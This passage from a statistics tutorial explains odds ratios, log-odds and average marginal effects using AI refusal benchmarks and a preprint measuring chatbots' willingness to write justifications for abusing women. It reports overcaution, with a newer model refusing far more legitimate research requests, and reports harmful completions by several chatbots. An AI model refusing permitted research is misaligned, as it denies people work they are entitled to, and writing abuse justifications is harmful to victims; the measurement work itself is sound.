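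The table shows what a coefficient of 1 does from five baselines. The odds ratio is e, or 2.72, in every row (all figures computed):

| Baseline rate | New rate | Exact change | Slope formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | +1.7 points | +1.0 |
| 10% | 23.2% | +13.2 points | +9.0 |
| 50% | 73.1% | +23.1 points | +25.0 |
| 90% | 96.1% | +6.1 points | +9.0 |
| 99% | 99.6% | +0.6 points | +1.0 |

The change from 50% is almost forty times the change from 99%. The slope formula gives the same answer for 10% and 90% because it measures the steepness only at the starting point. The exact changes differ because the curve gets steeper as the probability rises from 10% and flatter as it rises from 90%.

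The limit of b/4 also holds for exact changes, because the slope never exceeds b/4, but it's a loose limit when b is large. For the benign Opus prompts alone, the coefficient is 1.88 and b/4 is 47 points. The largest change this coefficient can produce is 43.8 points, which occurs when the two rates are equally far on either side of 50% (computed). The observed rise was 43.3 points, so the benign prompts started very near the rate at which a shift of this size has the most effect.

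The same change in probability can also require very different coefficients. A five-point rise requires a coefficient of 0.20 when it goes from 50% to 55%, but 1.84 when it goes from 94% to 99% (computed). The latter is nearly as large as the coefficient for the 43-point rise in benign refusals.

### A published case

*The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports an odds ratio of 36.9. The researchers sent 1,600 prompts to each of six chatbots in December 2025. Every prompt asked for a short first-person message in which a man justifies the digital abuse of a woman. The researchers varied her relationship to him (five levels, from marriage or cohabitation to strangers), the kind of abuse, whether she had ever consented, and how firmly she resisted.

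The outcome in the regressions is non-refusal. A response counts as a non-refusal if it contains a usable justification, with or without a warning, so an odds ratio above 1 in effect means that harmful completions are more common. The regressions compare two wordings of a request rather than two versions of a model, but the arithmetic is the same.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the justification in 54 of its 1,600 responses and ChatGPT 5.2 in 142. For each of them the researchers fitted

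logit(p) = intercept + relationship + kind of abuse

In the reference case, the relationship is "stranger" and the abuse is image-based sexual abuse, such as sharing intimate pictures without consent, so only the intercept applies. Claude's intercept is −6.69. Marriage or cohabitation adds 3.61, which raises the predicted log-odds to −3.08 and the rate from 0.1% to 4.4%. If the abuse is instead tracking the woman's location or accounts, 1.99 is added for both relationships, so the log-odds rise from −4.70 to −1.09 and the rate from 0.9% to 25.2%. The odds ratio is 36.9 for both types of abuse, but the rate rises by about 4 percentage points in the first and 24 in the second.

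Here are the predictions for all four kinds of abuse, each from a stranger to a wife or live-in partner (computed from the published coefficients):

| Kind of abuse | Claude, odds ratio 36.9 | ChatGPT, odds ratio 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image-based sexual abuse | 0.1% → 4.4% | 0.9% → 4.4% |
| Tracking | 0.9% → 25.2% | 4.7% → 20.8% |
| Repeated sexual messages | 0.1% → 2.9% | 4.8% → 21.1% |
| Threats and coercion | 0.1% → 5.1% | 3.3% → 15.2% |

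ChatGPT's odds ratio is a seventh of Claude's, yet both end at 4.4% in the reference case. For sexual messages, ChatGPT's rate rises by about 16 points and Claude's by about 3. Claude's rise is clearly larger only for tracking. With the four kinds of abuse pooled, Claude went from 1 harmful completion in 320 prompts about strangers to 30 in 320 about wives and live-in partners, a rise of 9.1 points. ChatGPT went from 11 to 49, a rise of 11.9 points (computed). Claude therefore has the larger odds ratio, but ChatGPT has the larger pooled rise in percentage points.

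These predictions depend on the assumption that the coefficient for relationship is the same for every kind of abuse. The researchers' test found no significant departure from this assumption for either system, but with counts this low it could easily miss one. The predicted rise to 4.4% for image-based abuse does not appear in the raw counts, where ChatGPT gave one harmful completion out of 80 about strangers and one out of 80 about wives and live-in partners.

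Claude's odds ratio of 36.9 is large in good part because Claude so rarely complied when the woman was a stranger. The preprint reads too much into it when it claims that its effect sizes "carry more interpretive weight than the rates they index" and takes the 36.9 as a sign that Claude puts marriages and strangers under different regimes. Suppose ChatGPT had given one harmful completion about strangers instead of 11, with no change for wives and live-in partners. It would have been a safer system, but its odds ratio, computed from the pooled counts, would have risen from about 5 to about 58. Claude's odds ratio also depends on its single harmful completion about a stranger, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 275. The finding that intimate labels raise the harmful-completion rate in both systems is much better supported than any comparison of how strongly they do so.

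### Ceilings and floors

A refusal rate of 100% can't rise. The Opus versions in RefusalBench each refused every dual-use request, and in a separate check with 15 plainly harmful prompts, each refused all 75 times. Weidener and colleagues conclude that Opus 4.7 refuses more legitimate research with "no corresponding gain in harmful-request detection". This describes the results correctly, and the extra refusals do hinder researchers, but the test couldn't have shown a gain because Opus 4.6 already refused every harmful prompt. The paper's 95% interval for each dual-use rate runs from 98.4% to 100%, or from about 4.1 to infinity in log-odds (computed). Opus 4.7 could be much better than Opus 4.6 at recognising dangerous requests, or no better at all, and the scores would be the same. To find out, an evaluator would need harmful prompts that Opus 4.6 sometimes answered, perhaps because the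 wording disguises their purpose.

Refusal rates in the borderline tier were also at their ceiling, except on the five prompts about writing bioinformatics scripts. If all the non-refusals came from those five, then Opus 4.6 refused about 5 of 25 responses to them and Opus 4.7 about 16 of 25 (computed). The refusal rate for the whole tier rose by 4.7 percentage points, but the rate for those five prompts rose by about 44. That is a shift of 1.96 in log-odds, compared with 1.88 for the benign prompts. Five prompts are too few to establish that the new version raised the log-odds by the same amount everywhere, but they suggest that the borderline tier changed little because most of its prompts were already at the ceiling, not because the effect was weaker.

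In the domestic-abuse study, four of the six chatbots (Mistral Small, DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 3 Next and Gemini 3 Flash) refused less than 1% of the prompts, and Mistral Small refused none. Changing "my wife" to "a stranger" made almost no difference to their refusal rates. This doesn't show that they treat the two cases alike, because a slightly greater tendency to refuse in one case would barely change the rate when a system complies nearly every time. The researchers call the paired comparison uninformative for these four. A stronger change to the prompt did raise refusal rates. With a preamble stating that the request fell under the EU directive on violence against women, the six chatbots together refused 1,918 of 1,920 prompts.

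Limited room for refusal rates to change also distorts comparisons between models. When Weidener and colleagues varied the system prompt, the refusal rates of the two Anthropic models changed by at most 6.7 points, while those of the three models from other companies changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points. Opus 4.7 already refused about 91% of the full test, so the strict wording that raised Amazon Nova Pro's rate from 0% to 86.7% could not raise Opus 4.7's rate much. But this ceiling can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused only about 75% of the full test and its rate changed just as little.

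### Log-odds as a hidden tendency

Talk of a "stronger tendency to refuse" that the rate fails to show needs some justification, and there is a standard one. Norton and Dowd derive the logistic model from a score that nobody observes. For refusals, the score on a given try is

score = b0 + b1·change + b2·prompt type + random term

and the model refuses if the score is above zero. The random term stands for the luck of the draw in choosing words and for everything about the prompt that the other terms leave out. If it follows the standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal one, then the chance of a score above zero is exactly 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is the sum of the other terms.

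On this view, a new version shifts the whole bell curve by b1, and the refusal rate rises by the share of the curve that crosses zero. A small shift moves many responses across if zero lies under the middle of the curve, but hardly any if nearly all of the curve is already past zero. The height of the curve at zero is p(1 − p), the same factor as in the marginal effect.

The score has no natural unit, since the data reveal only whether it was above or below zero. What the regression estimates is the shift relative to the spread of the random term, which has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81. The benign coefficient of 1.88 is thus a shift of roughly one standard deviation. (A coefficient therefore also reflects variation that the analyst hasn't measured, as Mood (2017), in *Logistic regression*, points out.)

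The hidden tendency matters most when conditions change. A model with log-odds of 5 refuses a type of request 99.3% of the time, and one with log-odds of 9 refuses it 99.99% of the time. Few tests would distinguish them. If a cleverly worded request lowers both log-odds by 3, the first model refuses 88% of the time and the second still refuses 99.8% (computed). An evaluator who worries about determined attackers has good reason to care about the difference in log-odds. But a test in which both models always refuse can't measure it, and clever wording may not lower both log-odds by the same amount.

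Users see only answers and refusals, not the underlying tendency to refuse. For a biologist using the model, a coefficient of 1 means 23 more refusals per hundred requests if the baseline refusal rate is 50%, but fewer than one more if it is 99%. Calling these the same effect doesn't help her. For most purposes, Norton and Dowd recommend reporting changes in probability, averaged over the cases in the data, because researchers usually care about the size of an effect and not only its sign.

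A system may also have no graded tendency to refuse. In RefusalBench, 99.8% of the refusals by Anthropic's models had the same reason label. Weidener and colleagues read this as consistent with a policy-driven filter that returns a few stock refusals. Such a filter could score each request and block those above a cut-off, which would fit the hidden-score picture fairly well. But if it blocks every request that names a listed toxin, the refusal rate for those requests is 100% by rule, and there is no underlying tendency to refuse them that could be stronger or weaker.

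A decision about what users will experience should therefore be based mainly on the probabilities. The log-odds are more useful for guessing how a model will behave under pressure, as long as some of the evidence comes from prompts where the rate is not close to 0% or 100%.

### How coefficients get misread

The most basic mistake is to read a coefficient as a change in the rate, so that 0.5 becomes 50 percentage points. Because of the b/4 limit, a coefficient of 0.5 can't change any probability by more than 12.5 points, so this reading overstates the change at least fourfold. The overstatement is much larger when the baseline is near 0% or 100%. For example, from a baseline of 1%, a coefficient of 0.5 adds about 0.6 points (computed).

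In a model with only two outcomes, a positive coefficient always means a higher probability. This is not necessarily true when an evaluator uses three or more labels, such as refusal, compliance with a warning and plain compliance, and fits a multinomial logistic model, which compares each label with a reference label. *The analysis of randomized response "ever" and "last year" questions*, a paper on survey statistics, warns that a negative coefficient in such a model doesn't imply a lower probability. Suppose refusals rise from 10% to 40% of responses, compliance with a warning rises from 10% to 20%, and plain compliance falls from 80% to 40%. With refusal as the reference, the coefficient for compliance with a warning works out to −0.69, although its probability has doubled.

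Within one regression, coefficients correctly rank the effects of yes/no inputs that start from the same baseline, because a larger shift in log-odds from the same point always produces a larger change in probability. The ranking can be wrong when the baselines differ, as the comparison of Claude with ChatGPT showed, or when the inputs have different units. In Norton and Dowd's drug model, the coefficient is 0.842 for being female and 0.0388 for each year of age. Thirty years of age therefore add 1.16 to the log-odds, more than the difference between the sexes.

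Finally, writers quote an effect without its baseline. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* reports in its abstract that intimate wording amplified non-refusal 10.8-fold in Claude. The figure comes from 300 matched pairs of prompts, which the researchers chose partly because similar prompts had produced harmful completions before. The abstract doesn't give the two rates, so a 10.8-fold increase could mean a rise from 5 harmful completions to 54, which is 16 percentage points, or from 25 to 270, which is 82 (computed).

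## Averaging the effect over prompts

Because a logistic coefficient produces a different change in probability at every baseline, an evaluator who wants one figure in percentage points must either average these changes or pick one kind of prompt and report the change for that. In the model of the benign and borderline Opus rates, where the change of version has a coefficient of 1.71, there are three common ways to do it (all figures computed):

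- The average marginal effect is the mean of the predicted changes over a stated collection of prompts. The predicted refusal rate rises by 39.8 points on benign prompts and 8.3 on borderline ones, so with equal numbers of each the average marginal effect is 24 points.
- The effect at the mean of the inputs is the predicted change for one imaginary prompt whose inputs all equal their averages. Prompt type is 0 for benign and 1 for borderline, so the imaginary prompt has a type of 0.5. Its predicted rate goes from 68.4% to 92.3%, which is also a rise of 24 points.
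- The effect at chosen values is the predicted change for a kind of prompt that the evaluator picks. For benign prompts it is 39.8 points.

The first two figures agree only by chance, and they differ once the evaluator adds the 47 dual-use prompts. Both versions always refused these, so the dual-use coefficient is infinite, although software usually stops at some large number such as 20. The average prompt is now one-third borderline and one-third dual-use. Adding a third of 20 raises its predicted refusal rate above 99.9% for both versions, so the effect at the mean is less than a tenth of a point. The average marginal effect over the same prompts is 16 points (computed).

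### The average case may not exist

An average prompt can have values that no real prompt has, such as being one-third dual-use, and political scientists have run into the same problem with people. Hanmer and Kalkan (2013), in *Behind the Curve*, examined articles from 2006 in three leading political science journals. Of those that modelled yes/no and similar outcomes, 68% gave effects for an average case and 1% averaged the effects over the real cases. Nearly a fifth of the articles using an average case reported averaging yes/no inputs as well, which can produce a voter who is 12% Black. Squared terms cause a less obvious problem. In a 2004 American election survey, the respondents' average age was 47, but the average of their squared ages was the square of 50, so the two inputs for the average respondent implied different ages.

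Hanmer and Kalkan used that survey to model whether people voted for George W. Bush or John Kerry. Even after they rounded every input to a possible value, the average respondent was a 48-year-old white woman with an associate's degree, no party affiliation, moderate politics and mild disapproval of the Iraq war, and nobody in the survey fitted that description. The model gave her a 60% chance of voting for Bush, while the average prediction over the real respondents was 51%, which matched his share of the vote. Changing her view of the economy from "the same" to "somewhat worse" lowered her predicted chance of voting for Bush by 17 points, but the same change lowered the real respondents' chances by an average of 4 points.

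The average case tends to exaggerate the effect because averaging the inputs can place it on the steep middle of the curve when most real cases sit near the flat ends. Suppose half the prompts in a test have log-odds of −4 under the old version, a refusal rate of 1.8%, and the other half have log-odds of 4, a rate of 98.2%. A new version adds 2 to the log-odds of every prompt. The refusal rate rises by 10.1 points for the first half and 1.6 points for the second, an average of 5.8. The average case has log-odds of 0, and its rate rises by 38 points, almost four times the largest rise for any real prompt. Refusal data often look like this, with some kinds of request nearly always refused and others nearly always answered.

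An effect at chosen values avoids the problem if somebody cares about the chosen case. Hanmer and Kalkan give the example of Hillary Clinton's vote on an immigration bill when she was a senator, which is sensible to predict, unlike the vote of an average senator. A company that sends one standard request thousands of times a day has an equally good reason to estimate the effect for that request alone, though it would also want the overall average.

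### How to compute it

For a change of version, the average marginal effect over n prompts is

(1/n) · Σ [ p(new version, prompt i) − p(old version, prompt i) ]

where each p is a prediction from the fitted model. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Fit the logistic model to the labelled responses from both versions.
2. Predict the refusal probability of every prompt as if the old version had answered it, by setting "change" to 0 and leaving the prompt's other inputs as they are. Do this even for prompts that only the new version answered.
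3. Predict every prompt again with "change" set to 1.
4. Subtract the first prediction from the second for each prompt.
5. Average the differences.
6. Compute an interval for the average.

There are two main ways to do the last step. The delta method combines the standard errors of the coefficients with how far an error in each would move the average. For the coefficient of the version change, this sensitivity is the mean of p(1 − p) over the new version's predicted rates p. In the two-tier Opus model it is 0.104, so an error of 0.1 in the coefficient moves the average marginal effect by about one percentage point (computed). The variance of the average is approximately gᵀVg, where g is the list of sensitivities and V is the matrix of the coefficients' variances and covariances. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of the average.

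The other way is to resample whole prompts. The evaluator draws prompts at random from the test, with replacement, until there are as many as before, and keeps all the responses to each one together. Then come steps 1 to 5 on the new collection. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In RefusalBench it would make sense to draw whole triples, since the three prompts in a triple share a task. (The delta method also needs standard errors that allow for the likeness between responses to one prompt.)

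The two intervals support slightly different claims. *Average treatment effects on binary outcomes with stochastic covariates*, a paper on psychological trials, points out that the usual standard errors for average marginal effects treat the inputs as fixed, as if a repeat of the study would use the same ones. In related models, this makes the standard errors too small. In a refusal test, the inputs are the prompts. Treating them as fixed is fine for a claim about those 141 prompts, but a claim about protein-design requests in general needs an interval that lets the prompts vary.

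The marginaleffects package for R and Python computes average marginal effects and their intervals from a fitted model. The *Experiments* chapter on its website covers factorial designs, where the researcher varies two things at once, for example by testing two model versions under each of two system prompts. A program's default method is worth checking, because two tools that were popular with political scientists when Hanmer and Kalkan wrote used the average case unless the user changed the setting.

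### When the raw difference is enough

The predicted refusal rates for the two Opus tiers were each off by a little under two points, but the average predicted change is right. The observed rates rose by 43.3 and 4.7 points, a mean of 24.0, and the predicted changes of 39.8 and 8.3 points have the same mean up to rounding. Freedman (2008) proves in *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression* that the average predicted change always matches the observed one when the two groups have the same mix of inputs.

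The proof is short. Maximum likelihood forces the predictions for the new version's responses to add up to its actual number of refusals, and does the same for the old version. If both versions answered every prompt equally often, the prompts behind the new version's responses are simply all the prompts. The average prediction for the new version over all prompts is therefore its raw refusal rate, and the same goes for the old version. Subtracting one average from the other gives the raw difference in rates, whether or not the logistic model is correct. (The argument covers ordinary logistic models, and predictions from models with random intercepts need more care.)

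Both Opus versions received every prompt the same number of times, so the 15.9-point difference between their overall rates estimates the average marginal effect over those prompts without a regression.

A regression becomes useful when the versions were run on different prompts. Suppose Opus 4.7 had been run on all the benign prompts but only 10 of the 47 borderline ones, and had refused those at the same 96.2% rate. Its raw refusal rate over both tiers would be 80.0%, compared with 62.4% for Opus 4.6. The difference would be 17.6 points instead of 24.0, because the newer version was run on fewer of the prompts that both versions nearly always refuse. A logistic regression on these incomplete data, with predictions averaged over all 94 prompts, gives 24.9 (computed). This differs from 24.0 because the errors in the two tiers no longer cancel. Taking the difference within each tier and averaging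 the two would give 24.0 without a regression, but this becomes impractical when the prompts differ in ten ways instead of one.

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models give in more easily to left-wing users than to right-wing ones. Simulated users argued with four openly available models for five turns, and a panel of other models labelled whether each response accepted the user's argument. The researchers fitted logistic regressions and reported the results as average marginal effects in percentage points.

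In one experiment, each simulated user had a political profile and chose which side to defend. By the last turn, the models accepted the arguments of left-wing users 81.9% of the time and those of right-wing users 37.4% of the time, a raw gap of 44.5 points. The average marginal effect was 36.5 points (95% interval 33.0 to 40.0). The regression held constant, among other things, how far the model's opening view was from the user's, and left-wing users often defended a position the model already held.

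Elbouanani and colleagues then changed the design so that users of every political profile defended both sides of each question, with arguments typical of that profile, and the gap fell to 13.6 points. The two figures are averages over different conversations, so the fall has more than one possible cause. But a comparison of users who defend the same position is much easier to interpret, and the adjustment in the first regression had not come close to providing one.

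A third setting used arguments that people had posted on a debating website, and the gap there was 7.6 points. The models accepted only about a fifth of those arguments by the end, compared with more than half in the first experiment, and the same coefficient produces a smaller gap in points when the baseline is low. The difference between 7.6 and 36.5 is therefore not a direct measure of how much the models' bias differed between the two settings.

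The researchers also trained one model, Qwen3-8B, further on political articles from Wikipedia and, separately, on articles about the same subjects from Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. The gap in favour of left-wing users was 13.1 points after the Wikipedia training and −1.2 points after the Grokipedia training. The main attraction of average marginal effects is that readers can understand numbers like these without converting them.

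### Linear or logistic

An analyst who wants a difference in percentage points could estimate it directly with a linear probability model, which treats the refusal rate as a sum of effects. Gomila (2021), in *Logistic or linear?*, recommends this model to psychologists who run experiments. He argues that logistic models are often neither optimal nor justified for estimating the effect of an experimental treatment, and that their results require extra steps to interpret and often remain hard to understand even then.

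A linear model can get the average effect right even when it predicts impossible probabilities, which is the usual objection to using one. The fit that predicts a 106% refusal rate for Opus 4.7 on borderline prompts still gives a coefficient of 24.0 points for the change of version, exactly the right average (computed), because both versions answered the same prompts. If the version is the only input, the model makes no impossible predictions. A linear regression that compares two randomised groups just compares their means, according to guidance from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

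Linear models also handle a separate intercept for every prompt better than logistic models do, which is one reason the economist Marc Bellemare (2013) prefers them. A logistic model with 141 prompt intercepts has to estimate each from a handful of responses, and the errors bias the coefficient of interest. Statisticians call this the incidental parameters problem. Prompts that both versions always refuse have no finite intercept. In a linear model of a balanced test, adding the prompt intercepts does not change the estimated difference. Bellemare grants that a logistic model does no harm when the researcher assigned the treatment at random.

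Freedman is a less straightforward ally of the linear side than he may look. His complaint is about the logistic coefficient. Random assignment guarantees that the treated and untreated groups are alike, but it can't guarantee that the log-odds are a sum of effects, and if they aren't, it's unclear what the coefficient estimates. He simulated an experiment in which treatment raised the success rate from about 50% to about 72% in a way that no logistic model describes. With 5,000 subjects, the true difference in the log-odds of the two rates was 0.939. The averaged predictions from the wrong logistic model gave 0.937, and the coefficient gave 1.134. With a different background variable in the regression, the coefficient was around 3 while the truth was still near 1. (Part of this gap would remain even if the logistic model were right, because of how odds ratios behave when groups are pooled.)

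Freedman recommends averaging the predictions or using the raw rates, and he proposes the slogan "Cross-tabulation before regression." He distrusted linear regression too. Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, quote his warning that when researchers adjust experimental data by regression, "almost anything can happen". They advise care with any such model and add that a good design, such as randomising within groups of similar subjects, can often provide the same benefits in advance. In Freedman's set-up, each subject has two possible responses, one with treatment and one without, and the researcher sees only one of them. Evaluators of language models can go further than such designs because they can give the same prompt to both versions of the model and see both responses.

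The case against the linear model is stronger when the data are unbalanced. Khoudary's summary of Gomila's paper cites a result by Horrace and Oaxaca (2006) that the bias of a linear model grows with the share of its predictions that fall below 0 or above 1. *regress, probit, or logit?*, a post by the makers of the statistics program Stata, reports simulations in which the true model was logistic or probit and the linear model could give wrong marginal effects however large the sample.

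In the incomplete Opus test, which has only 10 borderline prompts for the newer version, a linear regression on version and tier gives a rise of 33.3 points, compared with 24.9 from the averaged logistic predictions and 24.0 from the full test (computed). The linear coefficient is a weighted mean of the two tiers' changes, and a tier's weight depends on how many responses it has from each version. The benign tier got about three quarters of the weight, although it has half the prompts, so reading the coefficient as the average effect over all prompts overstates the rise by about nine points. An analyst can fix this by fitting a separate change for each tier in the linear model and then averaging those changes over the prompts.

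A smaller objection is that the textbook formula for standard errors in linear regression assumes a constant spread, while the spread of a yes/no outcome depends on its probability. Analysts usually use robust standard errors instead, which don't need that assumption.

The choice between linear and logistic regression often makes little difference. A statistics page from MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, cites a 2010 paper by Mood in which the two gave almost identical results, and similar findings by Battey, Cox and Jackson (2019). Khoudary reports Gomila's view that the objections to linear regression matter little in psychology, where researchers mostly want to estimate the effect of an intervention rather than predict individual outcomes.

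In the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Linear or logistic regression with binary outcomes* (2020), a reader questions that distinction, asking when anyone estimates a causal effect without being interested in what could happen later. The objection seems right for refusal tests. An evaluator who measures a 24-point rise usually wants to know what will happen to requests outside the test, and adding 24 points to a rate of 90% gives an impossible 114%. A logistic prediction always stays between 0% and 100%, though it may still be wrong.

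When both versions answer every prompt, the dispute hardly matters because both methods give the raw difference. If the data are incomplete, averaged logistic predictions are a safer default than a plain linear coefficient. In either case, the evaluator should report the raw rates for each kind of prompt next to the estimate, because a large discrepancy between them needs an explanation.

### Choosing the prompt mix

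An average effect always belongs to some collection of prompts. RefusalBench has equal numbers of benign, borderline and dual-use prompts because that suits a comparison of tiers. Real users of a biology assistant surely send far more benign requests than dual-use ones. To get the average for another prompt mix, an evaluator multiplies the change in each tier by that tier's share of the mix and adds up the results:

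average change = Σ (share of tier) × (change in tier)

The mixes in the second and third rows below are hypothetical, since Weidener and colleagues give no figures on usage (all figures computed from the published tier rates):

| Benign, borderline and dual-use shares | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds, as in the test | 75.0% | 90.9% | +15.9 points |
| 98%, 1.5% and 0.5% | 34.5% | 77.0% | +42.5 points |
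| 20%, 50% and 30% | 82.4% | 93.4% | +11.0 points |

The second row might resemble the prompts of an ordinary research group, and the third those of a laboratory that works on dangerous pathogens. Each version's refusal rate within each tier is the same in both rows, but the overall difference between the versions is 42.5 points for the research group and 11 points for the laboratory. Each figure describes the effect of the release only for its own mix of prompts, so an evaluator who publishes one average should say which mix it describes.

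Survey researchers and economists also make this distinction. EGAP's *10 Types of Treatment Effect You Should Know About*, a guide for people who run field experiments, distinguishes the average effect in the sample from the average effect in the population. With full compliance, the two are equal in expectation if the sample is a large random draw from a well-defined population. Benchmark prompts are almost never a random draw from what users type, so we can't assume the two averages will agree.

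Even a regression that includes the right prompts can average the effect over too many of them. Curran, Meyer and Wu (2026), in *Misleading Estimates from Nonlinear Models with a Binary Outcome*, examine studies that compare a group affected by a policy with a comparison group. Averaging the effect over both groups can be misleading, because the comparison group may be on a different part of the curve. When they recalculated several published results over the appropriate group alone, the differences were statistically significant. In refusal testing, for example, a regression might estimate the effect of a new filter for biology requests and include chemistry requests to account for other changes made at the same time. The effect should then be averaged over the biology requests only.

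Reweighting to usage data also assumes that real requests are sorted accurately into the tiers. With shares as lopsided as 98% and 0.5%, misclassifying a small fraction of benign requests as dual-use could double the dual-use share. For the Opus change this would barely alter the average, but it could badly distort an estimate of harmful completions. The usage data must also come from before the change or from users who didn't react to it, since people who keep getting refusals may rephrase their requests or move to another model. Finally, reweighting can't make up for kinds of request that the test left out, so RefusalBench can't be used to estimate how often either version refuses a question on vaccine side effects.

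The assumption most likely to fail is that a tier's real-world requests resemble its test prompts. The benign tier alone covers eight kinds of task, in proportions that Weidener and colleagues chose. By the majority-of-responses count, Opus 4.7 newly refused 13 of the 15 benign prompts that asked for a binder or a protein designed from scratch, but only one of the 10 about laboratory protocols and bioinformatics scripts.

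## Whether a change affects some prompts more than others

A release that raises refusals by 24 points on average may not affect all prompts equally. If it affects benign prompts more than borderline ones, statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (the version) differs between levels of another (the prompt type). Whether there is an interaction can depend on whether analysts measure effects in percentage points or in log-odds. The same four refusal rates, one for each combination of version and prompt type, can show an interaction on one scale and none on the other.

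### Two definitions of interaction

To measure an interaction in log-odds, the analyst adds a product term to the logistic model:

logit(p) = b0 + b1·change + b2·prompt type + b12·(change × prompt type)

The product equals 1 only when the new version answers a borderline prompt. Changing the version therefore shifts the log-odds by b1 on benign prompts and by b1 + b12 on borderline ones. The difference between these shifts, b12, is the interaction. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the shift is 1.88 on benign prompts and 0.85 on borderline ones, so b12 is −1.03 (computed).

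The exponential of b12 is 0.36. Software often prints this number in a column headed "odds ratio", but it is a ratio of two odds ratios, as Norton, Wang and Ai point out in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*. Here it is the odds ratio for borderline prompts, 2.35, divided by the odds ratio for benign prompts, 6.6.

On the probability scale, the interaction is a difference of differences:

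[p(new, borderline) − p(old, borderline)] − [p(new, benign) − p(old, benign)]

For Opus this is 4.7 − 43.3, or −38.6 percentage points. The two definitions agree that the release affected benign prompts more.

RefusalBench mainly criticizes Opus 4.7 for a fall in Youden's J, which is also a difference of differences. It equals the change in refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the change on benign ones, or 0 − 43.3 = −43.3 points. The same comparison is undefined in log-odds because both versions refused every dual-use prompt.

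With F(x) standing for 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), the logistic model turns the difference of differences into

F(b0 + b1 + b2 + b12) − F(b0 + b2) − F(b0 + b1) + F(b0)

If the product term is zero, b12 drops out and leaves

F(b0 + b1 + b2) − F(b0 + b2) − F(b0 + b1) + F(b0)

Without a product term, the interaction in points is zero only if b1 or b2 is zero, or if the four log-odds happen to balance around zero. Otherwise, because of the curve's shape, the same shift in log-odds changes the probability by more points for one kind of prompt than for the other. The earlier model of the two Opus tiers had no product term, yet its predictions imply an interaction of 8.3 − 39.8, or −31.5 points. Most of the observed −38.6 points can therefore be explained without a product term.

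For two other models in RefusalBench, the product term is very close to zero. From benign to dual-use prompts, GPT-5.5's refusal rate rises from 57.9% to 87.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rises from 3.8% to 17.0%. The odds ratio is 5.2 for both models. But GPT-5.5's rate rises by 29.8 points and Gemini's by 13.2, a gap of 16.6 points with a 95% interval from about 7 to 26 (computed, treating all responses as independent). An analyst comparing log-odds would find no sign that the two models react differently to dual-use prompts, while one comparing percentage points would conclude that GPT-5.5 reacts more than twice as strongly.

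### When the two scales disagree

The scales can also point in opposite directions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 both refuse borderline prompts far more often than benign ones (the last four rows are computed):

| | Opus 4.6 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign refusal rate | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| Borderline refusal rate | 91.5% | 54.0% |
| Difference | +58.2 points | +51.0 points |
| Odds ratio | 22 | 38 |
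| Risk ratio for refusals | 2.7 | 18 |
| Risk ratio for non-refusals | 0.13 | 0.47 |

Switching from a human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen raised Opus's refusal rate by more percentage points than Grok's, but Grok had the larger odds ratio. The comparison also depends on which risk ratio is used, because Grok's refusal rate rose by a larger factor while Opus's rate of other responses fell by a larger factor.

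Grok's odds ratio is high largely because its benign refusal rate is close to zero. That doesn't help a tuberculosis researcher choose between the models. When she moves from benign to borderline requests, she will get 58 more refusals per hundred requests from Opus and 51 more from Grok. The raw borderline refusal rates, 91.5% for Opus and 54.0% for Grok, probably matter more to her than either increase. The odds ratio is useful to someone who wants to know how strongly the pathogen affects each model's refusals, separately from the model's general tendency to refuse.

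The data don't show which model reacts more strongly on either scale. If we treat the responses as independent, the 95% interval for the 7.2-point gap runs from −2.5 to 16.9. Grok's odds ratio is 1.8 times that of Opus, with an interval from 0.7 to 4.6 (computed). We can conclude only that both models react strongly.

A model change can produce the same kind of reversal. Suppose a new version raises refusals from 2% to 5% on cooking questions and from 40% to 55% on medication questions. The rise is 3 percentage points for cooking and 15 for medication, but the odds ratio is 2.6 for cooking and 1.8 for medication. With cooking as the reference, the product term is −0.34 and the difference of differences is +12 points (computed). A developer could correctly say that the change affected cooking questions more, as measured by the odds. But in 10,000 questions of each kind, users would get 300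 extra refusals about cooking and 1,500 about medication.

In published comparisons too, which prompts show the largest gap can depend on the scale. Weidener and colleagues write that the gap between Anthropic's models and the others is largest on borderline prompts, where Anthropic's models refuse 93.1% of the time and the others 16.5%. That is true in percentage points, with a gap of 76.6 points on borderline prompts, 74.8 on dual-use prompts and 30.9 on benign ones. In odds, the gap is largest on dual-use prompts, where the odds ratio is infinite because Anthropic's models always refused, compared with about 68 on borderline prompts and 5 on benign ones (computed).

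Those figures also show that the paper's overall odds ratio of 21.03 for Anthropic's models doesn't hold in every tier. The regression behind it has no product term for provider and tier, so it fits a single odds ratio to all tiers. Using 21 for benign prompts would overstate their odds ratio about fourfold.

In *Stata tip 134*, Dow, Norton and Donahoe (2019) constructed an example in which three measures of the same effect support different conclusions. The rate rises from 5% to 10% in one group and from 10% to 19% in the other. The effect looks weaker in the second group by the risk ratio (1.9 versus 2.0), stronger by the difference in rates (9 points versus 5), and the same by the odds ratio (2.11 in both).

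If the two groups start from the same rate, the group that ends higher has the larger rise in points, in risk ratio and in odds ratio, so the three measures always agree on which group rose more. This is why Dow and colleagues say the usual remedy in policy evaluation is a comparison group with a better-matched baseline. An evaluator could similarly compare kinds of prompt that the old version refused about equally often.

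Effects also differ on every scale when a factor raises one model's refusal rate and lowers another's. GPT-5.5 refused borderline prompts slightly less often than benign ones (51.9% against 57.9%), while Opus 4.6 refused borderline prompts far more often.

### The argument of Ai and Norton

In 2003 the economists Chunrong Ai and Edward Norton argued that researchers routinely misread product terms. Their abstract, quoted in the blog post *Interaction terms in nonlinear models* (2008), covers the size, sign and statistical significance of an interaction.

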